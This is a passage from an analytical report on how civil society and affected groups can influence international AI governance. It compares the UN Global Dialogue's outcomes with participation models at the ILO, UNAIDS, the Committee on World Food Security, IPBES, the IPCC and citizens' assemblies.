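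The UN defines inclusion as a genuine opportunity to contribute and "to see those contributions reflected in outcomes". The Co-Chairs' Summary is the main outcome of the first meeting, so one test of inclusion is whether the coalitions' demands appear in it. López and Tammsaar released the 18-page document on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The table compares ten of the coalitions' main demands with the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence", where the co-chairs thought participants were beginning to agree.

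| The coalitions' demand | Closest match in the four areas |
|---|---|
| Build technical and institutional capacity as well as connectivity | Close: capacity, "not access alone" |
| Base AI governance on international human rights law | Partial: consider human rights throughout the AI life cycle, with no mention of law |
| Protect children, including from manipulative design | Partial: protect children from AI-related harms |
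| Collect data about under-documented people, with their consent | Partial: gaps in data, with no mention of consent |
| Give marginalised groups an effective part in the meetings | Partial: "multistakeholder engagement", with no groups named |
| Ban or suspend uses such as biometric mass surveillance | None |
| Require human rights and environmental impact assessments | None |
| Clarify liability and give people a right to a remedy | None |
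| Require gender impact assessments before deployment | None |
| Treat exploitative labour and AI's environmental footprint as core issues | None |

The co-chairs included general aims but left out the measures that would bind companies or governments. A demand missing from the four areas may still appear elsewhere in the 18 pages as a view some participants expressed. The co-chairs may also have understood the demand but concluded, perhaps rightly, that participants did not agree on it.

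The matches are weak evidence that the coalitions influenced the text. López and Tammsaar wrote of "respecting, protecting and promoting human rights", but those words were already in the title of the fourth cluster in May. The General Assembly had made human rights a theme of the Global Dialogue in 2025, and the EU, Australia and Uruguay raised them in Geneva. Any of these could explain the match without any influence from the coalitions. Protecting children also had wide support. The Center on International Cooperation singles it out among the summary's recurring themes, and Guterres announced a child safety pledge at the meeting.

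The coalitions published their demands before the summary came out, so the co-chairs could have read them, but the timing doesn't show whether the co-chairs used them. Some of the demands were older than the meeting. In May, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) had already asked for red lines (prohibited uses of AI) and a standing agenda item on human rights and gender equality. The co-chairs could therefore have taken up a demand from that submission, from a speech in Geneva or from the later assessment. A specific proposal that only the coalitions had made would be better evidence of influence if it appeared in the summary. Their call for data about under-documented people, collected with consent, comes closest, but the co-chairs mentioned only gaps in "data", which governments had also discussed.

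IISD reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres also raised red lines, as one of his four priorities for the meeting, alongside safety, capacity and transparency. Only capacity appears by name in the four areas, so the co-chairs did not necessarily leave out red lines because civil society had asked for them. A subject on which governments disagree is unlikely to count as convergence, whoever raises it.

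Safety is the most striking omission from the summary. According to the ITU, governments were the only group whose written submissions ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity is one of the summary's four areas, but the closest they come to safety is a clause about weighing opportunities against risks and the passage on children. This is the pattern one would expect if governments' preferences had prevailed, though it doesn't prove that they did, because people can agree that safety matters most and disagree about what to do.

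The coalitions can currently see which demands are missing but not why. The co-chairs could make influence easier to trace by publishing the main proposals they received, with their reasons for including or omitting each one.

### Access to the AI summits

Governments that host AI summits issue the invitations, so they have more control over who attends than the UN's organisers did in Geneva. Britain invited governments, leading AI companies, civil society and academics to Bletchley Park in 2023, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). They took part in round-table discussions, and Britain published the chairs' notes. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the discussion "broad and inclusive", but it was the countries attending that agreed the Bletchley Declaration.

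Roles were much the same in Geneva three years later. Outsiders could join the discussion, and the chair wrote it up. But a union could apply to attend the Global Dialogue without knowing anyone in government, whereas at a summit it had to be on the host's list.

The later hosts in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi also brought in people from outside governments, and civil society groups have used the summits to hold their own meetings. MAP-AI organised discussions during the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and drew on them when preparing for Geneva. Such meetings help groups agree on what they want, but the officials drafting the summit's declaration don't have to attend. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027. Rémy Friedmann, a Swiss foreign ministry adviser, told the 8 July meeting that his government wanted to involve stakeholders from the start and work through existing communities.

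Hosts can also include more states. When France led the G7's AI discussions in 2026, it involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. These governments could each press their own concerns, but they attended at France's invitation, and a future host could leave them out.

### Agreements between companies or between two powers

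Companies had a larger role in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines. Stakeholders might also have been able to put their names to the same text as governments at the Global Dialogue if negotiators had kept that option in the 2025 resolution.

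It is practical to have companies sign because they would have to arrange the tests and send the alerts. A data workers' union could not promise to do either, but it might have asked for a deadline, or for the alerts to go to the public as well as the other signatories.

Only the two governments take part in talks between the United States and China, so the other 191 UN member states have no right to speak there, and neither do non-state groups such as trade unions. On 25 September 2026, presidents Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington without a binding agreement on AI. They agreed to continue an "AI dialogue" and to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

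These talks could matter more to people affected by AI than anything in the Co-Chairs' Summary, because the two countries produce most of the world's notable AI models. There are good reasons to keep some exchanges private. Two governments trying to work out whether an AI agent has attacked a power grid need to talk quickly, and may share less if others are listening. But they could still publish their definition of an incident and their rules for when to warn other countries. Outsiders could then point out what the definition misses.

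Even the results of such talks can be hard to check. After the two presidents met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026).

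### Who will agree the text in 2027

Delegations could speak freely at the first Global Dialogue because it had no negotiated text and nothing in its summary committed them. For the second, in New York in May 2027, governments will try to agree on "common understandings", and stakeholders may only contribute to them.

Suppose the co-chairs propose a sentence saying that governments should not use AI to monitor peaceful critics. The dissident's government could ask them to delete it. If the co-chairs want every government to agree, as UN negotiators usually do, they may have to weaken or drop the sentence. Exiles could submit evidence of the surveillance, and the co-chairs would have to take it into account. But they could not insist on keeping the sentence, and they might not be present when it was removed.

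Governments have a fair argument for settling the text themselves. They would have to carry out most of it, and they are more likely to honour a text they negotiated than one a charity helped to write. A common understanding would also have more authority than a summary by two ambassadors. The coalitions could cite it when a government broke its commitments, as they already cite General Assembly resolutions.

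The drawback is that the common understandings may be even more general than the Co-Chairs' Summary. The Center on International Cooperation sees this as the central difficulty of a universal forum, because including every country makes it harder to agree on more than the minimum all of them will accept. A vague agreement on capacity-building could still bring money for testing translation systems in Tigrinya, but a vague one on human rights would do less for the dissident, since her government could sign it without changing how it acts.

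Outsiders will probably have the most influence before the second meeting opens. The Center on International Cooperation expects that what happens in the months between the two meetings will determine whether broad participation turns into political agreement. In January 2026, before the first meeting, its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed a "practical, transparent, and predictable" process for stakeholders. If the new co-chairs published drafts and left time for comments, a union could respond to specific wording. For the Geneva meeting, it could only send its views on a broad theme and wait for the summary.

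The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the co-chairs use the UN Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the consultations. That would give the Panel's choice of topics more influence. A subject the Panel covered thinly, such as data work, would then be harder to get onto the list of priorities unless a delegation raised it independently.

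Stakeholders can only recommend wording, but they can still persuade a delegation to propose it in the negotiation. One sympathetic government is enough, and the EU and Uruguay already share some of the coalitions' aims on human rights. This route favours groups with staff in New York, where the co-chairs and other ambassadors work all year. Groups based elsewhere may have to travel there, and will need visas from the United States, which largely stayed away from Geneva.

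## Procedures that give outsiders a formal place

A union that works through a friendly delegation depends on that government's goodwill, which may end with the next election. Some international bodies in other fields instead have rules that give people from outside governments a formal role, and the strongest right any of them grants is a vote.

### Votes for workers and employers

Workers and employers have had votes at the International Labour Organization (ILO), now the UN agency for labour standards, since governments founded it in 1919. Each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote as individuals, so a worker delegate can vote against her own government. The government nominates all four, but the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations must agree to its choice of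 employer and worker delegates. The government also pays for the delegates' travel.

The conference needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a convention, a treaty that countries may then ratify. If everyone votes, governments have half the votes, so they can't adopt a convention without votes from some employers or workers. Workers have a quarter, so they can block a convention if other delegates with just over 8% of all votes join them.

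In 2011 the conference adopted a convention on domestic workers by 396 votes to 16, with 63 abstentions. Domestic workers' groups had campaigned for it and took part through the workers' side. Most member states still haven't ratified it, but each had to submit it to its parliament or another competent authority. Governments have no such obligation for the UN Panel's findings.

However, the votes belong to organised workers. The ILO estimated in 2018 that about 2 billion people, more than 60% of the world's workers, worked informally. Few of them belong to a union. A data worker without a union might be represented by a delegate from a federation of teachers and civil servants. Where a government controls the unions, it can in effect choose the worker delegate too, although other organisations can challenge the delegate's credentials.

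Voting would suit the Global Dialogue's common understandings better than the UN Panel's findings, because a vote can't determine whether a dose was translated correctly. Even at the Global Dialogue, the ILO's arrangement would be hard to copy, because employers and workers have national organisations, but no federation represents patients who receive AI translations or children who use chatbots.

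### Seats without votes on the UNAIDS board

The board of UNAIDS, the UN's programme on HIV and AIDS, gives non-governmental organisations (NGOs) five of its 38 seats, one for each of five regions. Governments hold 22 seats, and the UN agencies and World Bank that sponsor the programme hold 11. Only governments can vote, according to *The NGO Delegation's Terms of Reference* (UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation, 2023).

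Under a UN resolution quoted in UNAIDS (2021), the NGOs decide how to choose their delegates, and the board then formally approves their choices. In practice the sitting delegates advertise vacancies, interview applicants and choose their successors. Each of the five regions has a main delegate and an alternate, who usually becomes the main delegate later, so ten people share the work. They serve two years, or three at most.

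Delegates can speak in the board's debates, join the sessions that draft its decisions and present an annual report on problems they think others have neglected. The civil society coalitions in Geneva had no comparable role in drafting the Co-Chairs' Summary.

The best evidence that these seats matter comes from a guidance note on HIV and sex work. UNAIDS staff wrote the first draft without consulting sex workers, and it aimed to abolish sex work. According to UNAIDS's *Report by the NGO Representative* (2020), the delegates and a global network of sex workers' projects presented evidence against that approach. The final note, published in 2007, took an approach based on sex workers' rights. The change followed a specific objection and matched it, so influence is easier to see here than in the Geneva summary.

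The delegates also claim part of the credit for a 2012 decision that saved the HIV programme at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The office had planned to fold the programme into a division on substance misuse, and the delegates argued against this with support from some governments and UN agencies. More recently, a delegate wrote in Frontline AIDS's *A critical time for UNAIDS* that the NGOs had objected to a plan for the programme's future because it didn't explicitly mention rights and inequalities. The board then asked for action on inequalities to run through the whole plan.

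The delegates or their organisations wrote all three accounts. In the 2020 report, they acknowledge that others contributed to the results. Their survey for that report had only 50 respondents, all with direct experience of the delegation, and 64% of them thought it had made a "major difference" to the board.

Members of the UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation are not paid for their work. Their own organisations must release them for at least ten hours a week, and they must speak and write English well, a requirement the delegation admits may exclude much of civil society. UNAIDS funds a small office that arranges travel, translates some documents and helps delegates consult people in their regions. An NGO hosts the office to keep it somewhat separate from UNAIDS staff.

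This arrangement can bring in people who rarely sit on international boards. Most delegates have always been people living with HIV or members of groups at high risk, such as sex workers and people who inject drugs. But the ten sitting delegates choose their successors and may prefer people who think as they do, and a patient in Malawi can't vote out the delegate for Africa. Some people also can't risk taking a public seat, especially if their country treats them as criminals.

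In 2025 the UN Secretary-General proposed closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026 to save money. *UNAIDS Board Rejects 'Sunsetting', Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the board rejected the idea on 26 October 2026 and chose to turn the programme into a smaller "hub". The NGO delegates will nominate two community representatives to the team planning the change. The executive director thanked activists, governments and donors for saving the programme, but only governments had votes. The staff had already shrunk from 608 to 294. A formal seat gives outsiders little influence if the body loses its funding. This could also happen to any outsiders who won a place at the UN Panel, since it depends on donations.

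### A civil society mechanism beside an expert panel

The UN's Committee on World Food Security resembles the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue combined. Governments meet every year to negotiate recommendations, and a separate panel of experts writes reports for them. Since 2010 the committee has also had a Civil Society and Indigenous Peoples' Mechanism, through which farmers, fishers, farm workers, consumers and others organise their own participation.

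*Food sovereignty and convergence spaces* (Claeys and Duncan, 2019) evaluates the mechanism using 46 interviews and 82 survey responses. Claeys and Duncan describe themselves as scholar-activists with a long involvement in the mechanism, so they know it well but aren't neutral. The mechanism has 11 groups, called constituencies. Small farmers elect four coordinators because they make up most of the world's hungry people, and each of the other ten constituencies elects two. Another 17 coordinators come from different parts of the world, for a total of 41. NGOs are deliberately limited to one constituency, which keeps professional campaigners from speaking over the people most affected.

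Any organisation that works on food can take part in the mechanism. It does not claim to speak for all of them, since participating organisations "represent themselves" (CSIPM, 2023). A fishers' group that disagrees with a common position can therefore say so in its own name.

Participants have more rights in the committee than stakeholders have at the Global Dialogue. Under rules set out by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, they may submit documents and formal proposals and join any debate without waiting for governments to finish. Only member states vote and take decisions. The mechanism also has four seats on an advisory group that helps plan the committee's work, while businesses have one seat and resent the difference.

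People in the mechanism credit it with several results, including a place for agroecology in the committee's 2018–2019 work programme and strong wording in its 2016 recommendations on connecting small farmers to markets. Claeys and Duncan report these claims but did not set out to test them. The mechanism can propose wording but has no right to keep it in the final text. In one statement to the committee, the CSIPM regretted that a plan for putting the committee's recommendations into practice no longer mentioned Indigenous peoples.

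The committee's expert panel, the HLPE-FSN, also takes public comments. It consulted the public on the scope of a report about Indigenous peoples' food systems before writing it. It also publishes early drafts, and Ackermann commented on one on behalf of the mechanism. If the UN Panel did the same, a data workers' group could ask for a chapter on working conditions before the members settled the outline.

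Governments and international organisations paid 91% of the mechanism's costs in 2017. The 2018 budget allocated 11% to advisory group meetings and about twice as much, 23%, to consultations in regions and constituencies, which keep representatives in touch with the people they represent. Anyone planning a similar mechanism for AI would need to budget for both.

The mechanism's main weakness is that it has no formal place for hungry people who don't belong to an organisation. One interviewee said that drawing up the list of participating organisations "politically is the point where you exclude or include people". Small farmers' networks hold a disproportionate number of the regional posts. NGO staff who help the working groups described "chasing" busy farmers' leaders for their views. Nobody under 30 answered the evaluators' survey.

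The committee's October 2025 session still attracted 102 civil society organisations and 52 business associations and foundations (Committee on World Food Security, 2025). The United States dissociated itself from the session's report. Formal rights for outsiders evidently don't guarantee a powerful government's support, though nothing suggests that they caused the US decision.

For AI, the constituencies might include data workers, patients, disabled people, children's organisations and speakers of neglected languages. The five coalitions that assessed the Geneva meeting already coordinate this way, but they lack public money and the right to submit proposals to governments.

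### Opening the scientific assessment itself

Outsiders can also contribute to an assessment while experts are writing it. IPBES, the biodiversity body, has done this for Indigenous and local knowledge since its member governments adopted IPBES's *Approach to recognizing and working with indigenous and local knowledge* (2017). The procedure has four phases:

1. Indigenous peoples and local communities help define the assessment's questions.
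2. Authors gather evidence from many sources, including recorded oral accounts, songs and ceremonies as well as publications.
3. Communities review drafts.
4. IPBES shares the results with them.

Each IPBES assessment has a liaison group of authors who must make sure that it reflects Indigenous and local knowledge. Some members come from Indigenous or local communities, while others only study them. IPBES selects all the members, so a community cannot replace one it distrusts. The group also meets community representatives at dialogue workshops. The report on the first workshop for the biodiversity monitoring assessment (IPBES, 2025) has sections on participants' consent and on what they gain from taking part.

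In its 2019 global assessment, IPBES reported that nature was generally declining more slowly on Indigenous peoples' lands than elsewhere. The procedure should produce findings like this, but published research also supported this one, so IPBES might have included it without the procedure.

The procedure depends on IPBES's trust fund and in-kind help from partners, and the number of workshops depends on what IPBES can afford. It is also slow because some communities need time to consult elders or extended families before they agree to share anything. IPBES also acknowledges that knowledge about one valley may lose its meaning or legitimacy when authors merge it into a global summary. Anyone who uses the web platform must join a public, searchable register, which would be dangerous for the dissident.

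The UN Panel could easily adopt the first phase. Data workers know what instructions they receive, how long they have for each answer and which images keep them awake, and journals don't cover most of this. If data workers helped to plan a chapter, its authors would at least know what to look for. Panel members could then cite a published report of the workshop.

The IPCC relies more on written comments. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) describes how governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists then chooses authors from among them for their expertise and for balance of region, gender and discipline. Observer organisations admitted by the IPCC's member governments can attend plenary sessions and ask to speak, but have no part in decisions.

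Reviewing a draft IPCC report is easier than becoming an observer. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register as a reviewer, and the authors must consider every comment. The IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors received 78,007 comments from experts and governments, or about 333 per author. At that rate, the UN Panel's 40 unpaid members would have to answer more than 13,000 comments.

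Review doesn't help if authors disregard the comments. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The InterAcademy Council, a body of science academies, examined the IPCC's procedures in 2010 and found that reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. Outsiders could discover this only because the comments and replies were on record.

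Open review also favours people with time and good English. A nurse who wanted to correct one paragraph about translation would have to learn that a draft existed, then find the paragraph among hundreds of pages. The UN Panel could make this easier by sending hospitals and unions short extracts in their own languages, each with a specific question.

### Choosing people by lottery

All these procedures favour people who belong to an organisation or can write a technical comment. A lottery can reach others.

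The 2021 Global Assembly on climate chose its members by lottery from around the world. Its organisers used population data to draw 100 places at random, with more populous places more likely to be picked. Local organisations approached people near each place, and a second lottery chose 100 members from those willing to take part, so that the group roughly matched the world's population in age, gender, education and other respects. The members came from 49 countries and deliberated online for 68 hours over 11 weeks. The organisers paid them a stipend and arranged interpreters and internet access.

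Members of the assembly presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow before their work was finished. Governments had not commissioned it and didn't have to answer it, and nothing in the summit's outcome can clearly be traced to it. But the assembly did show that people with little schooling and no English can discuss a technical subject across continents, given enough support.

Assemblies on AI have so far been national or smaller. In November 2023 a British organisation, Connected by Data, recruited 11 members of the public by lottery to follow events around the Bletchley summit. They asked, among other things, for a global governing body on AI that would include citizens and affected groups. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU's Council, 60 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends in Brussels discussing AI and gave their recommendations to the government.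 Groups this small can show what people conclude when they have time to question experts, though not what a whole country thinks.

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them a balanced briefing, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. In 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one for Meta with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as companies tell users that they are talking to a chatbot. In late 2025 the lab ran a forum on AI agents for a group of companies, with about 500 people in India and the United States. Participants were warier of using agents in areas such as health and finance than for everyday tasks.

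The sponsor chooses the questions in such polls. A company might ask how human its chatbot should seem but not whether it should pay data workers more. The company can also act on the answers directly, which the UN Panel can't. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the principles that won broad support, and it showed less social bias in tests than a model trained on the company's own list. This is one of the few exercises where public input visibly changed an AI system, though all the participants lived in one rich country.

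### Consultations and surveys

Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the organisers opened an online consultation in which anyone could propose priorities for AI and vote on other people's proposals. More than 11,000 people and 200 expert and civil society organisations took part. The organisers reported broad support for stronger AI governance, but the summit's declaration contained only general principles, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it.

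The eleven thousand people who took part were volunteers, and someone who already followed AI policy was much more likely to find the website than a farmer without a computer. The result is therefore a good source of ideas but a poor measure of what the public wants, and adding more volunteers would not correct this.

Surveys with careful sampling are better for that purpose. The Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI well. This suggests that many people are content to let their government regulate AI, but a large minority are not.

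The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the start of 2025. About 70% thought AI needed regulation. Trust in AI was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%), but the difference could partly reflect who was missing from the sample. The researchers recruited respondents from online panels, whose members in poorer countries are probably richer, more urban and better educated than the general population.

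The Collective Intelligence Project runs its *Global Dialogues* survey every couple of months with about 1,000 people in some 70 countries. In 2025, about a third said they had at some point felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Frequent rounds can detect changes in how people use chatbots long before a three-year study ends. But each round averages only about 14 people per country, too few to draw conclusions about a single country such as Kenya or Peru.

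A survey would cost the UN Panel the least because others have already paid for it. But respondents can answer only the questions they are asked, and they never learn what happened to their answers.

### A 100-person assembly in numbers

Suppose a university organised an assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, to examine the UN Panel's draft report each year. The members would list what they thought was missing and which gaps mattered most, but they would not vote on whether findings were true. The UN Panel would publish a reply to each point with its final report.

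If a group makes up 1% of humanity, each draw has a 99% chance of missing it. The chance that all 100 draws miss it is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| Group's share of humanity | Number of people | Chance of no member among 100 | Assembly size needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 410 million | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 82 million | 37% | 299 |
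| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 90% | 2,995 |

Speakers of Nigerian Pidgin make up about 1% of humanity and speakers of Tigrinya about 0.1%. The assembly would probably have no Tigrinya speaker for years at a time. If 20 separate groups each made up 1% of the world, in any given year about seven of them would have no member in the assembly.

Refusals make small groups more likely to be left out. If people in a group that makes up 1% of the population accept the invitation half as often as everyone else, perhaps because they can't leave work, the group has about the same chance of being represented as a group of 0.5%. The chance that it has no member rises from 37% to 61%. An assembly limited to adults would also exclude more than a quarter of humanity.

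Reserved seats would guarantee a group a place. On a body of 100 members, one seat for a group that makes up 1% of the world's population would be exactly proportional. But that member would have to speak for 82 million others, and nobody could tell whether her views were typical. If the group had two members, they could at least disagree with each other.

Distortion begins when small groups get more than their share of seats. Suppose the organisers of a 100-seat assembly reserve two seats for each of ten groups, and each group makes up 0.1% of humanity. Together, 1% of the world's people then hold 20% of the seats. The assembly considers whether hospitals should use AI translation without first testing it in the local language. Of the other 80 members, 55% say yes, as do 55% of the people they were drawn from. All 20 reserved members say no, as does everyone in their groups.

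The vote is 44 in favour and 56 against, although about 54% of humanity would say yes. The organisers could correct the count by weighting each reserved member's vote at 0.05 and each other member's at about 1.24. The result would then be 54% in favour, but the 20 reserved members would have only one vote between them.

In this example the 20 may well be right, because AI may translate their languages badly and everyone else's well. The organisers should therefore publish the reasons separately from the count, and the UN Panel should reply to the reasons. A count from 100 people would also be only a rough guide, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

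Someone would also have to choose which groups got seats. If the UN Panel's members chose, they would probably pick groups they already knew about, although the main purpose of the assembly is to tell them what they have missed. Some groups can't have a reserved seat. For example, a seat for "people whose government monitors them" would require a dissident to identify herself.

Whoever writes the briefing could steer the assembly, so the organisers should let members call experts who disagree with the UN Panel. Paying members $15 an hour for 40 hours each would cost only $60,000, but interpreting, local hosts and recruitment would probably cost several times as much. Machine translation would be cheaper than interpreters, but it would be least reliable for the people the assembly most needs to hear.

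### What the present mandate allows

The UN General Assembly left the UN Panel's members free to form working groups and consult outside experts informally. IPBES treats people with local knowledge as experts, and the UN Panel could likewise treat a data worker as an expert on data work. The Assembly's resolution doesn't define "expert", though a government might object that the Assembly meant scientists.

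| Measure | Possible now? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Invite comments on the planned questions and a draft, and publish replies | Yes | Members' time |
| Set up a group of members to gather evidence from workers, patients and others | Yes | Outsiders could advise but not decide |
| Hold dialogue workshops | Yes | Donors would have to pay |
| Respond to an assembly or survey that a university runs | Yes | Future members could stop responding |
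| Let civil society elect permanent advisers | Only informally | A guaranteed role needs a resolution |
| Reserve some of the 40 seats for affected groups | No | The Secretary-General must propose members for their "outstanding expertise" |
| Give stakeholders the right to table proposals in the 2027 consultations | No, though the co-chairs could invite proposals | The resolution promises only to take contributions into account |
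| Give stakeholders a vote | No | Only governments may agree common understandings |
| Pay for any of this from a guaranteed budget | No | The Assembly allowed only existing resources and donations |

The members could still hold a short comment period before they present their first annual report in May 2027. An assembly on AI would take longer, so it could more realistically examine a later report. The Global Assembly's sessions alone lasted 11 weeks, after months of recruitment.

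States can consider the larger changes during the review that begins after September 2027. They are more likely to accept outsiders as advisers with the right to speak and make proposals than to give them votes. At UNAIDS and the Committee on World Food Security, governments let outsiders take part but kept every vote. The ILO, which is more than a century old, remains the exception in giving outsiders votes.

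## How advice without enforcement changes decisions

Governments hold all the votes at most international bodies, but people without votes can still change how governments vote. The UN Panel depends on this kind of influence. It can't order a hospital to test its translation software, but a health ministry or a court can, and might do so because of something the Panel published.

### How a finding reaches people with power

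Advice without enforcement can change decisions by settling facts. Suppose two delegations disagree about whether hospitals need rules on AI translation. If both accept the evidence on Tigrinya, they can discuss who should pay for testing, when they might otherwise have spent the whole session on whether dangerous errors occur. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, made a similar point when he said that the Preliminary Report gave decision-makers a shared scientific language, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*.

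Advisers can also put a subject on an agenda. The Global Dialogue must hear the UN Panel's annual report, so a subject in the report reaches governments even if no delegation asked for it. This effect is hard to measure. At the General Assembly's High-Level Week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Most of that increase would probably have happened without a panel, because AI had changed so much.

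Officials who draft laws often borrow existing wording. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its definition of an AI system closely follows the one in the OECD's voluntary principles. A phrase from an advisory report can become law in the same way, and the law may then omit whatever the report omitted.

Scientific advice gives small delegations expertise they could not pay for. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A diplomat who covers AI, fisheries and peacekeeping can cite a chapter by the UN Panel instead of commissioning a study. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the Panel gives all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But countries also need staff who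 can use the evidence. A ministry without engineers may read that translation systems fail in some languages but be unable to test the system its hospitals use.

A published finding also makes inaction harder to defend. "We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said when the UN Panel released its Preliminary Report. A hospital can plausibly call an error unforeseeable until a warning is published, but after that a patient's lawyer or a journalist can ask why nobody acted on it. The risk of ignoring a finding therefore depends on who is free to ask that question. A government that monitors dissidents and controls the courts and newspapers can ignore a finding on surveillance at fairly low risk.

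Courts can turn scientific advice into an obligation, even though the scientists who gave it can't enforce it. A judge can't run her own study of the climate or of a chatbot, so she may rely on a scientific assessment when she rules on what a government or company should have known.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Some assessments have these effects and many don't. Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, studied efforts to link research with decisions about the environment and development. They concluded that information is more likely to influence decisions when the people involved see it as having three qualities:

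- credibility, meaning that the evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate
- salience, meaning that the information is relevant to what decision-makers need to know
- legitimacy, meaning that the people who produced it were unbiased, treated opposing interests fairly and respected different values

Publishing advice sooner often leaves less time to review it. The UN Panel published its September brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident while world leaders were gathering in New York, which made it highly salient. To do so, the members released an "advance unedited version", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and that the IPCC's slow cycles leave time for extensive review. A finding can't inform a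 decision that has already been made, but having to withdraw a finding could damage trust in the members' next report.

The AI Safety Report involves a similar compromise. Bommasani explains that its writers may use work that no journal has reviewed. They judge this work by its originality, its impact and how openly its authors describe their methods and limitations. This lets them cover recent models, but readers have to trust the writers' judgement more than they would if every source had passed peer review.

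Credibility can also conflict with political legitimacy, which is why negotiators argued over how close governments should be to the UN Panel's experts. People also disagree about which process is legitimate. Diplomats might trust a report on surveillance more if governments had approved it line by line, but that approval would make the dissident trust it less.

Some measures improve two qualities but weaken the third. For example, publishing replies to outsiders' comments could make the UN Panel's report more credible and more legitimate, but might delay it until after a negotiation. Cash and colleagues recommend investing in communication, translation and mediation between experts and decision-makers, which reduces these conflicts but takes time and money.

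### How small islands used the IPCC

Bommasani considers each of the IPCC's six assessment reports closely tied to international climate policy, such as the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement. This link alone is weak evidence of influence, because governments schedule the reports to suit their negotiations. The history of the 1.5°C limit is better evidence because each step is documented.

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, small island states wanted to limit global warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The large emitters preferred 2°C and prevailed, but the islands secured a commitment to review the goal by 2015 in light of the latest science. During that review, IPCC authors presented their findings to negotiators, including the risks to coral reefs and low-lying coasts. The officials who ran the discussions concluded that governments could not regard 2°C of warming as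 safe. In December 2015, governments agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

Diplomacy also contributed to this result. The islands had campaigned for years, with Tuvalu, a country of about 10,000 people, among the most persistent. The Marshall Islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, had assembled a coalition of rich and poor countries. But the scientific findings gave countries with tiny delegations an argument that did not depend on their economic power.

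The IPCC's influence is clearer in the next step. Governments in Paris asked it for a report on 1.5°C of warming, which it published in 2018. The IPCC found that to stay within that limit with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. That December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the report, which suggests they did not think it harmless. Three years later in Glasgow, governments adopted a decision that included the same 45% cut from 2010 levels by 2030. They probably would not have chosen that combination of figures without the IPCC.

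The Glasgow decision changed governments' stated obligations more than their actions. Global emissions kept rising, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times.

In the Netherlands, an IPCC finding helped change government policy. The IPCC reported in 2007 that rich countries would need to cut emissions to 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020 to have a good chance of limiting warming to about 2°C. The environmental foundation Urgenda and nearly 900 citizens sued the Dutch government for planning smaller cuts. In 2019 the Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25%, relying heavily on the IPCC's range. The government closed a coal-fired power station years early to help comply. None of the citizens had a seat in the IPCC, but they could use its published work because a national court was willing to hear them.

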